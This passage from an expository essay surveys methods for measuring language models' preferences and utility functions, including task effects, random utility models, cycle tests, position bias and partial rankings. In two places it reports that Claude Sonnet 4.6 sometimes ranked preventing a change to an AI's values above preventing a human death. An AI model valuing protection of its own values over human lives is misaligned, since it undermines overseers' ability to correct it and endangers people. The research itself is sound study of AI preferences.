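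Goldstein does not discuss models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model could write down the three views about A and B and average them, which would make "21%" by far the most probable next words. It would still select its output by probability, as the argument requires, but the incoherence would be gone. Separate conversations might still start from different views, or weigh them differently, and reach conflicting answers. Andrews notes that forecasting models with extended reasoning still violated consistency checks substantially. The argument does not show that incoherence is inevitable in models that reason this way, so whether they are incoherent has to be measured.

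### How the task changes the measured preferences

If preferences belong to the model, they should stay the same when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five models and more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment, they used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, such as averting one death in a given region or receiving $1 million. Each model compared every pair of outcomes in five settings. One was a plain question, and in the others the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before answering.

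The overall order hardly changed between settings, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.96. The researchers did not find this surprising, because Mazeika and colleagues had already reported that models agree on the order of very different outcomes, such as ranking saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. Closer comparisons were less stable, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In the school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video scripts and for none in the other three settings.

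Exchange rates also varied between settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap must be measurement error, since the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true rate never changed. Two settings typically differed by less, a factor of 1.55. Even so, anyone claiming that a model values one life at a certain number of others needs to specify the setting.

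Trhlik and colleagues also ran a second experiment to check whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect. Models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance alone would produce.

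All five models favoured countries of the Global North more when answering the plain question than they did on average across the settings. Earlier studies that used only plain questions therefore measured preferences in one setting, not an average over the ways people use the models.

These results could mean that a model has different preferences when it writes different things, or that it has one aim, such as pleasing the user, and expects a Reddit post and a school essay to call for different answers. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate these explanations. The video script is especially ambiguous because the model writes it in the first person for the user to read aloud, so its choice may be a guess about the user's preferences. Someone who only wants to predict the model's choices can record the setting and ignore this ambiguity, but someone who wants to know its goals has to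 resolve it.

### Testing one role at a time

Andrews advises giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within the batch. This advice covers choices as well as credences. For example, one batch might concern groceries and another a retirement portfolio.

The case for treating roles separately is stronger for utilities than for credences. A buyer for a hospital and a buyer for a restaurant should want different things, but a weather forecaster and a farmer with the same information have no good reason to disagree about the chance of rain. If a model reports 30% in one role and 60% in the other, the observer learns something important about its beliefs that separate tests would miss. The exception is a role that comes with its own beliefs, such as a character who distrusts all forecasts.

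Keeping the role fixed may not produce coherent choices either. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, used system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to have OpenAI's o1-mini act as a basic agent, an economist or a biotechnology expert. Each role made 25 budget choices in each of 100 runs. The average efficiency index was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. The index compares each role's choices only with that role's other choices, so mixing up the roles can't explain the low scores.

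These scores are so low, however, that they need independent confirmation. An agent would score 0.125 if one good cost eight times as much as the other and it always spent its whole budget on the more expensive one, whichever that was. A biotechnology expert has no obvious reason to do this, and misunderstood instructions or faulty processing of the answers could also produce such a low score. The number of violations does not distinguish the roles either, at 99, 100 and 88 in the same order. Wen also lists an index of 0.873 for the GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested, whereas Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues' averages were above 0.997. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), four other models averaged between 0.953 and 1.000 without an expert role, so roles may well reduce consistency, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

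Testing by role also limits what the observer can predict. A model that makes coherent choices as a retirement adviser may choose differently as a grocery buyer, or when a user talks it out of the role. An observer who has found a utility function for each of ten roles still has to know which role the model will adopt in use. This may be the hardest part of a safety test, since the worrying behaviour could appear only in a role that nobody thought to test.

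### Cycles that no agent has

Ignoring roles can make a model's preferences look incoherent when they aren't. For example, a model might rank three charities differently depending on what it is writing, but always follow the ranking for that task.

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | A | B | C |
| School essay | B | C | A |
| Reddit post | C | A | B |

An observer who pools equal numbers of choices from each task finds A chosen over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. An agent that adopted one of the tasks' rankings at random on each trial would produce the same majority cycle. No utility function fits the pooled choices, although a different one fits each task perfectly. Goldstein's cycle arises in the same way. The four rankings have unequal weights, and for each pair the model reports the option favoured by the rankings with the greater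 total weight.

A single agent with cyclic preferences that made a mistake a third of the time would leave the same pooled record. An observer who noted the task for each choice can tell which explanation is right by sorting the record by task. This is harder if the model changes roles without being told to. One test is to ask about all three pairs in one conversation, where the model might keep to one role. But the model can also see its earlier answers there, and may avoid a cycle only to stay consistent with them.

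Pooling can hide incoherence as well. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in one role, and has the opposite preferences in another. If the two roles contribute equal numbers of choices for each pair, each option in a pair is chosen half the time. The pooled record then looks like that of an agent that is indifferent between all three options, which is coherent, even though no utility function fits the preferences in either role.

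## Treating inconsistency as noise around a utility function

If an agent picks A over B in fifteen conversations and B over A in five, an observer can treat the five as noise. The observer assumes that the agent has a utility function and that random error affects each choice, then estimates the utilities from the choices. Mazeika and colleagues summarised language models' choices this way. The method produces utilities even when no utility function describes the choices well, so the observer also needs to measure how well the estimated utilities fit the choices.

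### What random utility models assume

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, and that a person picks whichever option is higher at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently,

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where u is an option's average utility, s is the standard deviation of its utility, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B:

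log-odds of A over B = (u(A) − u(B)) / s,

where s is now a single noise level for all options. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, 1 means that the agent picks A about 73% of the time, and 2 means about 88%.

Both models give each option one average utility regardless of the alternative, and both assume that the size of the errors does not depend on which pair the agent is comparing. An observer can test these assumptions against the agent's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add, so an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal standard deviations gives 89%, so the choice between the two models matters little here.

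The assumption about errors fails when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose two couriers differ only in that one costs a cent less. An agent may pick the cheaper one nearly every time, because nothing else separates them, even though it hardly cares about a cent. The Bradley-Terry model infers a large utility gap from this and wrongly predicts that the agent will choose the cheaper courier over a van much more often than it chooses the other courier over the van. The same problem appears in Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, where the higher of two steps won 97% of direct comparisons with the lower one but sometimes did worse than it against the same outside statement.

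Even when the assumptions hold, an observer can infer utility differences from choices only relative to the noise level. An agent with a utility gap of 1 and a noise level of 1 chooses exactly like an agent with a gap of 3 and a noise level of 3. The observer therefore can't tell whether an agent chooses more consistently because it cares more or because its choices are less noisy. Halving a language model's temperature doubles every fitted utility difference, although the scores behind its answers stay the same. If an agent always follows the same ranking, no finite utilities fit best, and the observer learns only the order.

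### A ranking from a cycle

Suppose an agent's log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. It picks the first option of each pair 73%, 73% and 60% of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle. The observer can still fit utility differences to these log-odds by least squares, which gives utilities of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Comparison | Measured log-odds | Difference in fitted utilities | Remainder |
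|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The fit ranks A first and C last, and it predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%. If the observer asks about each pair equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives nearly the same utilities (0.18, 0 and −0.18).

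The remainder is the same on all three pairs and forms a cycle. The squares of the measured log-odds add up to 2.16. The squared utility differences account for 0.24 of this, or 11%, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 89%. Someone who saw only the three utilities could not detect the cyclic part.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, show that any record of pairwise comparisons splits in this way, however many options it covers and even if some pairs are missing. One part consists of differences between utilities, and in the other each option's wins and losses cancel, as they do for A, which beats B by 0.8 and loses to C by 0.8. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the whole record, so the observer can state each part as a share of that total. When the record covers every pair equally, an option's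 utility is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero for itself. A's utility is (1.0 − 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.2.

The circular part can have two sources. One is conflict within triangles, which the observer measures by adding the log-odds around three options. The sum is 2.4 in the example and would be zero for an agent with consistent utilities. The other source arises only when some pairs are not compared. If the observer arranges six options in a ring and asks the agent to compare each only with its two neighbours, the agent can prefer every option to the next one around the ring. No three options have all been compared with each other, so the observer can't detect this cycle by checking triangles. Studies that let a program select which pairs to ask about can therefore miss such cycles if they check only triangles.

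Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. To find where the ranking should be distrusted, they suggest taking any pair in a triangle and dividing the triangle's sum by three times the pair's fitted utility gap. If the result is larger than 1 in absolute value, the circular part outweighs the ranking. In the example, the result is 4 for A and B. Among six films rated by Netflix customers, only the pair *Witness* and *October Sky* exceeded 1, with values of 3.6 and 4.1 in two triangles. The order of these two films also changed with the scoring method.

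A large circular part can come from real preferences or from noise. An agent that weighs several criteria can produce the same cycles consistently, and Jiang and colleagues see no reason in that case to consider the utilities more informative than the cycles. Noise produces a circular part because a utility function for 500 outcomes has only 499 adjustable differences, while the record has 124,750 comparisons. If the measurement error is equally large for every pair, about 99.6% of the squared error ends up in the circular part. The observer can distinguish the two sources by measuring everything twice, because only real cycles will recur. Any study that publishes fitted utilities should also publish the circular share and the share that sampling error alone would produce.

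### Cycles from a mixture of rankings

The usual test for cycles in variable choices is weak stochastic transitivity. An agent satisfies it if, whenever it picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. In both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model, an agent picks one option over another most of the time exactly when that option's average utility is higher. Both models therefore imply weak stochastic transitivity, and an agent that violates it fits neither.

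But a language model that ranks three charities differently for each task also breaks the condition when an observer pools its choices, even though it follows a ranking every time. Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for this. They assume that the agent has some ranking in mind at each choice and follows it without error, so the probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. This implies the triangle inequality,

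P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities if and only if the inequality holds for every ordered triple of options.

Their example is an academic adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But at most 10% of the adviser's rankings can put the library above the alumni centre, and at most 10% can put the coffee shop above the library. The remaining 80% or more must put the alumni centre above the coffee shop, so no mixture of rankings can produce the 70% figure. An equal mixture of the three charity rankings passes the new test.

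When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight students, six broke the inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for being prone to cycles. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, gambles with equal expected winnings, and gambles for prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Of the 54 records, two broke the inequalities significantly, about what a 5% error rate would produce. Both came from the same person, which makes chance a less plausible explanation for those two.

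They also warn against counting cycles. Suppose an agent ranks 102 options consistently except for one reversed pair. Preferring the worst option to the third worst creates one three-option cycle, while preferring the worst to the best creates 100.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, but argues that the new test can miss them. Suppose a person answers all three questions once in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 the person makes the opposite choices. Every block contains a cycle, yet the inequality holds, because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98, which is below 1. A mixture of three transitive rankings gives almost the same percentages. To tell the two cases apart, the observer must keep each block's answers together, and nobody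 kept Tversky's data in that form.

Birnbaum also objects that the statistical test assumes a person's answers to different questions are independent, which Regenwetter and colleagues had not checked. In his own model, a person makes random errors but has preferences that stay fixed throughout a block of questions and may be cyclic. The observer asks each question twice per block to measure the errors. If the probability of an error is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an agent that contradicts itself 32% of the time has an error rate of 20%. For an invented record of 200 blocks that satisfied the triangle inequalities, the best fit had cyclic preferences in 66% of blocks and errors on about one choice in five. A version without cyclic preferences fitted badly.

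The second objection does not apply to language models if the observer asks each question in a fresh conversation with the same prompt and settings, because the answers are then independent. But in that case the only connection between the answers to three questions is the observer's decision to group them, and only the percentages are left to explain.

### Utilities from token probabilities

An observer has to guess the distribution of the noise in people's choices, but Buchanan and Foster prove that it is known exactly when a language model samples one token. Sampling is equivalent to adding a random amount, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, which yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Any set of scores puts the tokens in order, so every language model has a random utility function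 within a single prompt, and its preferences can be inconsistent only between prompts.

Researchers tested twelve models, seven of them open, on portfolios that each had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six axioms.

| Axiom | What the model must do | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758, 1.000 |
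| Reflexivity | Choose both letters equally often when they stand for the same portfolio | 0.000, 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857, 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually changes | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122, 0.920 |

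"Completeness" here measures only whether a model follows the answer format. The transitivity scores are strong evidence of ordered preferences, since a model whose third choice was random would score about 0.5.

The scores for irrelevant alternatives are harder to compare because they are based on changes in log-odds, which depend on each model's noise. Gemma 4 has the lowest score, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, 0.920, corresponding to log-odds shifts of roughly 2.7 and 0.16. But one percentage point of extra return, with the risk term unchanged, moves Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by 0.039. Measured in return, the third portfolio therefore shifts Gemma's valuation by about 1.8 percentage points and Llama's by about 4.2, so Llama's valuations may move more despite its better score.

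Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function,

V = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Because β is a ratio of two effects on the log-odds, the noise level cancels, and it can be compared across models. Take a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 8% and 25%. Qwen 3 8B, with a β of 0.0031, favours the second by about 1.3 units of V, and Ministral 3, with 0.0114, favours the first by 3.4. Yet their fitted functions imply that they pick their favourites about equally often, 60% and 58% of the time. Someone who saw only these percentages would conclude that the two models care equally about the choice.

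Researchers can also check the method on language models by training them to follow a known utility function, which they can't do with people. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and another as if it were 0.0045. They then estimated β from each copy's choices between pairs of portfolios outside the training data, and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates miss the target by more than three standard errors, but they are close enough to show that the method can recover a utility function when the model has one.

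It is less clear whether the untrained models have a utility function of this form. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' log-odds on pairs that the researchers selected to make β easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. Scores read directly from a model contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variation must have another cause. The formula may have the wrong shape, in which case some other assignment of utilities to portfolios would fit, or a portfolio's value may depend on which portfolio it is compared with. The split into a utility part and a circular part would distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report it.

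### Answer position

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster present every pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Suppose the log-odds of answering "A" are 1.7 when A is the safer portfolio and 0.9 when A is the riskier one. Half the difference, 0.4, is the preference for the safer portfolio, and half the sum, 1.3, is the bias towards the first position. After the correction, the model prefers the safer portfolio, even though it usually answers "A" in both orders.

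The correction works if the position bias is equally strong in both orders of a pair, even if it varies between pairs. It did vary for Qwen 3 8B, whose average bias favoured the first position on the selected pairs and the second on random ones. But if a model favours the first answer more strongly when that answer is the riskier portfolio, part of the position bias will be mistaken for a preference for risk, and comparing the two orders cannot reveal the mistake.

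The study's main text calls position bias harmless on the grounds that it appears only between identical portfolios, but an appendix contradicts this. The open models never chose by position when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but they picked the same position in both orders for 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and 42% of pairs designed to be equally good. Telling four small models to explain their reasoning first made the average bias stronger in all four and reversed its direction in one. Wang and colleagues found less position bias in models that reason before they answer, so the effect of reasoning may depend on how a model learned to do it.

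### When noise is the wrong description

Noise is the variation in a system's answers when the observer repeats the same prompt. More repetitions average it out. If noise is the only source of inconsistency, fitted utilities will predict new comparisons, and the circular part of the measured preferences will shrink towards zero as answers accumulate. At a temperature of zero there is almost no noise, so nearly every remaining inconsistency is a repeatable response to something in the prompt.

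Wording has steady effects of this sort. Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios to the open models in three ways.

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact table | β, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

A single utility function with some noise describes Gemma fairly well in all three. Llama is strongly averse to risk with one wording and almost indifferent to it with another. That gap is much larger than the range across all twelve models with the original wording, which is nearly fourfold. Asking Llama the original question a thousand more times would make the estimate for that wording more precise, but it wouldn't help predict what Llama will do with the table.

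An observer could treat the wording as random and average over many randomly drawn phrasings. This is reasonable for predicting a model's average behaviour across users whose phrasings vary in a similar way. But the average depends on which phrasings the observer includes, and it may differ from the estimate for every one of them. Llama's three estimates average 0.005, but a bank that always sends its customers' options as a table would get a model that nearly ignores risk. For that bank, the useful estimate comes from its own prompt, and only the variation between repetitions of that prompt counts as noise.

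## Keeping only what the choices agree on

A fitted utility function ranks every pair of options, including pairs on which the agent's choices conflict. An observer can instead keep the comparisons that the choices support and leave the other pairs unranked. Suppose an agent sends parcels by van, bicycle or drone, and chooses once from each menu of these options.

| Options available | The agent picks |
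|---|---|
| Van, bicycle | Van |
| Bicycle, drone | Bicycle |
| Van, drone | Van |
| Van, bicycle, drone | Drone |

The agent's choices from pairs fit the ranking van, bicycle, drone, yet it takes the drone when offered all three. No utility function fits all four choices, but an experimenter who offered only pairs would find no inconsistency. Manzini and Mariotti (2008) point out in *Categorize Then Choose* that four options allow 64 patterns of choice from pairs and more than 20,000 from all menus. In their experiment with people, menu effects like this one caused more of the inconsistency than cycles did.

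### Rankings that no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. To apply this rule, the observer counts, for each pair of options, how often the agent chose each one when both were available.

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Van and bicycle | 1 | 0 |
| Van and drone | 1 | 1 |
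| Bicycle and drone | 1 | 1 |

This method ranks the van above the bicycle and leaves the other pairs unranked. Adding "bicycle above drone" would imply that the agent made a mistake when it chose the drone from the full menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation includes every comparison an observer can make without treating some choice as a mistake.

The relation has no cycles if the observer has seen enough menus. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. The agent then couldn't choose any of the three from a menu of all three, because an option ranked above it would always be available. But the agent must choose something. The same argument rules out longer cycles, as long as the record includes a choice from the menu of all the options in the cycle.

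Most experiments on language models offer only pairs, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, Bernheim and Rangel's relation contains the same cycle. Offering all three together breaks the cycle, because if the agent picks A, C no longer ranks above A. A still ranks above B, and B above C, but neither A nor C ranks above the other, so the relation isn't transitive.

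Nishimura's transitive core needs only an agent's choices between pairs of options. It ranks x above y if x does at least as well as y against every option (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015, *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*). Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences among three packing tapes but prefers each of them to string. The transitive core then ranks every tape above string and leaves the tapes unranked relative to each other.

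Bernheim and Rangel also allow for conditions that may affect a choice but shouldn't matter to whoever evaluates it, such as the order of the options. The observer can rank x above y only if the system never chooses y over x under any of these conditions. A model that always answers "A" then gets no ranking, provided the experimenter uses both orders. The model whose ranking of three charities depends on what it is writing also gets no ranking if the observer counts the writing task as such a condition.

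This strictness can leave very few pairs ranked. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference?* repeats the criticism that the relation ranks fewer pairs as observations accumulate, since a single contrary choice permanently removes a comparison. Random sampling makes this worse for language models, because an option with a 1% chance of being chosen will eventually be chosen if the experimenter asks often enough. The observer could treat an option as never chosen from a menu if it is chosen at most 5% of the time. The relation still could not contain a cycle of fewer than 20 options, because each option would get at most 5% of the choices from the menu made up of that cycle, and the shares could not add up to 100%.

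Among people, the problem seems smaller than critics feared. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied Bernheim and Rangel's relation and the transitive core to standard laboratory and market data. For most individuals, both left little ambiguity about what to select from each menu. An earlier version of the paper found that Bernheim and Rangel's relation gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand. The good results therefore depend on how people actually choose, and language models may not choose the same way.

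A comparison can also survive because the agent makes the same mistake every time. If every prompt lists the van before the bicycle, a bias towards the first position will look like a consistent preference for the van. Bernheim and Rangel let the observer exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but the observer needs other evidence to identify those conditions.

### Discarding choices and counting swaps

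An observer who wants a full ranking can look for the one that conflicts least with the record. In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed discarding the fewest observations needed for some ranking to fit the rest. For the delivery agent, it is enough to discard the choice of the drone from the full menu, and the remaining choices give the ranking van, bicycle, drone. Every other ranking requires discarding at least two choices.

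Apesteguia and Ballester also measure how far each conflicting choice departs from a given ranking. They count the available options ranked above the one the agent took. Each counts as one swap, because it would have to trade places with the chosen option to make that option the best available. They add up the swaps over all the choices and select the ranking with the lowest total. If the ranking is van, bicycle, drone, taking the drone from the full menu requires two swaps. Two other rankings also have a total of two swaps, so the method leaves a three-way tie.

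The tie disappears if the experimenter asks about each pair twice and about the full menu three times, even if the agent repeats its answers exactly.

| Ranking | Discards, each menu once | Swaps, each menu once | Discards, with repeats | Swaps, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, bicycle, drone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Van, drone, bicycle | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Drone, van, bicycle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

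With the repeats, Houtman and Maks's method still puts the drone last, while the swaps method puts it first, even though only the experimenter's schedule has changed and the agent is the same. Weighting menus by how often they occur makes sense when they arise naturally, as a shopper's budgets do. An experimenter who designs the menus should justify the weights or check whether other weights give the same ranking.

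Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost never occur when menus appear with arbitrary frequencies. But experimenters often present every menu the same number of times, which makes ties more likely. When rankings tie, the observer can keep only what they agree on. Here, the tied rankings all put the van above the bicycle and agree on nothing else. Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives the same answer.

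But the two approaches can contradict each other. In an example adapted from Apesteguia and Ballester, an agent picks A over B nine times and B over C nine times. It also picks C over A once and B from all three once. Since the agent never chooses A when C is available, Bernheim and Rangel's relation puts C above A. The swaps approach puts A above C, because the ranking A, B, C needs only two swaps and any other needs at least nine. Bernheim and Rangel's comparison of A with C depends on a single choice between them, while the swaps ranking goes against that choice in order to fit the eighteen choices of A over B and B over C. For an agent whose answers vary at random, the swaps inference is more convincing, but it assumes that the agent has a transitive ranking to find.

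Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers such a ranking if, for every pair of options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all menus that contain both. Many models of random error satisfy this condition, but it can fail when an agent overlooks good options. Lu (2023) extends the result to purchases from budgets and also finds that some models of imperfect choice violate the condition the extension requires.

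### Sets of utility functions

The delivery agent may have made no mistake. Perhaps it can't rank the drone against the other two, and picks arbitrarily when it has to choose. Two utility functions can describe such an agent.

| | Van | Bicycle | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The other function | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only if both functions give it a higher value, and may choose any option on the menu unless it prefers another one there. It must then choose the van over the bicycle, but it can choose either option from each of the other two pairs, and either the van or the drone from the full menu. All four recorded choices are consistent with these rules.

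Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in 2004 when such a description is possible for lotteries. Their theorem keeps transitivity and independence but drops completeness. Its continuity axiom says that rankings survive in the limit. If the agent ranks each lottery in one sequence at least as high as its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach p and q, it must also rank p at least as high as q. Preferences that rank every lottery at least as high as itself satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

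the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in U.

If the preferences are also complete, one utility function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Otherwise the set of functions is not unique. For example, adding the average of two functions already in the set changes no preference, because whenever both rank one option above another, so does their average.

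A set of utility functions gives the observer ranges instead of exact utilities. Suppose a lost parcel has utility 0, a punctual one has utility 1, and a late one has a utility between 0.6 and 0.8. The agent can choose between a late parcel and a lottery in which the parcel either arrives on time or is lost. It prefers the late parcel if the chance of punctual delivery is below 60%, and the lottery if the chance is above 80%. Between these limits it has no preference, and the observer should not predict its choice without a further assumption.

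When the probabilities are also unknown, the observer needs pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. In 1995, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane gave axioms for incomplete preferences over the kind of acts that Anscombe and Aumann used. The result is a set of such pairs, in which each utility function is the same, or almost the same, in every state. The agent prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every pair.

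The observer can't combine a credence from one pair with a disutility from another. Suppose an agent is torn between the outlooks of the two umbrella agents, one with a credence of 0.8 in rain and a disutility of 2 for getting wet, the other with 0.05 and 40. Both outlooks favour the umbrella, so the agent takes it. But combining a credence of 0.05 with a disutility of 2 gives going without an expected disutility of only 0.1, below the disutility of 1 for taking the umbrella. An observer who kept separate ranges for credence and disutility would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent might leave the umbrella behind.

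A set of utility functions can represent gaps in an agent's preferences, but not strict cycles. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no function in the set can value A below B, B below C or C below A. Every function, however many there are, must therefore give all three options the same value, which would mean the agent has no strict preference among them.

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that someone with transitive but incomplete preferences may make cyclic choices when forced to choose. An observer can test for this by slightly improving the option the agent rejects in each choice. If the agent still rejects the improved option every time, it probably has cyclic strict preferences, which no set of utility functions can represent. If the improvements change its choices, it may have been picking arbitrarily, or it may have had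 only slight preferences.

### A separate ranking for each menu

In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler considered agents that may use different rankings for different menus. The delivery agent needs only two rankings. It could rank the van first, the bicycle second and the drone third when choosing from a pair, and use a ranking that puts the drone first when choosing from the full menu.

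An observer can explain any choices among n options with n rankings. The observer writes one ranking for each option, with that option at the top, and says that the agent used the ranking that starts with the option it chose. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that n − 1 rankings are enough, and that when there are many options, almost every pattern of choices needs all n − 1. Explaining choices among 500 outcomes with 499 rankings therefore reveals nothing about the agent.

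Forced choices between two options are even easier to explain. Any ranking and its reverse together account for every possible record, because one of them always puts the chosen option first. Manzini and Mariotti object that another theory of several inner rankings, by Green and Hojman, also excludes no conceivable behaviour.

A small number of rankings is informative when the menus are large. If two rankings account for choices from a thousand menus of ten outcomes each, they rule out at least eight of the ten outcomes in every menu. Specifying in advance which ranking applies where also helps. For the model with three charity rankings, the observer could assign one ranking to each writing task, then test each ranking on charities and menus that weren't used to find it.

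### Predicting with a partial ranking

From the delivery agent's four choices, a cautious observer would predict only that it won't send a parcel by bicycle when a van is available, even if a new option, such as a train, is added. The observer wouldn't predict whether it will choose the drone. A set of utility functions adds limits, such as the 60% and 80% chances for the late parcel. Since an observer who ranks nothing is never wrong, anyone who reports the accuracy of a partial ranking should also report how many choices it predicts.

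Partial rankings seem well suited to language models that rank very different outcomes reliably but waver between similar ones. The comparisons left open can also show developers where to test further. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death, depending on what it was writing. An observer should leave that comparison open for the model as a whole, without assuming that the model will choose harmlessly.

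An observer predicting a choice that falls in a gap in the partial ranking can add an assumption about how the agent handles indecision. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) discusses one such assumption, called caution. Suppose an agent's credences in rain range from 0.6 to 0.8, and it must choose between a bet on rain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the same prize. A cautious agent takes the lottery because its chance is known. Other agents may take the bet, so the observer has to test the assumption separately from the partial ranking.

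### Whether the retained part deserves trust

In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti argue that an observer of inconsistent choices needs a model of how the agent makes them. Without one, the observer has no reason to believe that only the choices without conflicts reveal preferences. The agent may always choose the van because it overlooks bicycles whenever a van is on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel's relation would then keep only this mistaken comparison, even though the conflicting choices may be sound.

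Manzini and Mariotti's categorise-then-choose model can resolve the conflict. In this model, an agent first compares groups of options, discards the losing groups, and then picks the option it likes best from what remains. When the delivery agent sees the van, the bicycle and the drone together, it might discard the two road vehicles as a group and choose the drone. When it sees only two options, it has no group to discard, so it follows its ranking of van, bicycle, drone. The model explains all four choices and yields a full ranking, but the ranking is right only if the agent really chooses this way. A different agent might make the same choices because it is careless with pairs and thinks properly only when it sees the full menu, in which case its favourite could be the drone.

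Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that selecting a model is difficult. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on bounded rationality, list three problems the pair raise: different models may fit the same choices, the elements of one model may have several interpretations, and the observer may be able to fill in those elements in more than one way. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for three such models, more than one version generally fits even when the observer has choices from every possible menu. Manzini and Mariotti would therefore also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say about a decision or physiological recordings taken while they make it. For AI systems, written reasoning and internal activity could serve the same purpose.

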